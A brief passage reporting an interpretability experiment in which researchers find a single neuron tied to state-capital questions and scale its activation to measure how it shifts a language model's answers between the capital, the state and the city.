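Arora and colleagues tested one neuron's effect on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used attribution to find the neuron, which is in layer 23 and has an automatic description that mentions the word "is" in references to state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 and measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. Changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on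 most of the questions.
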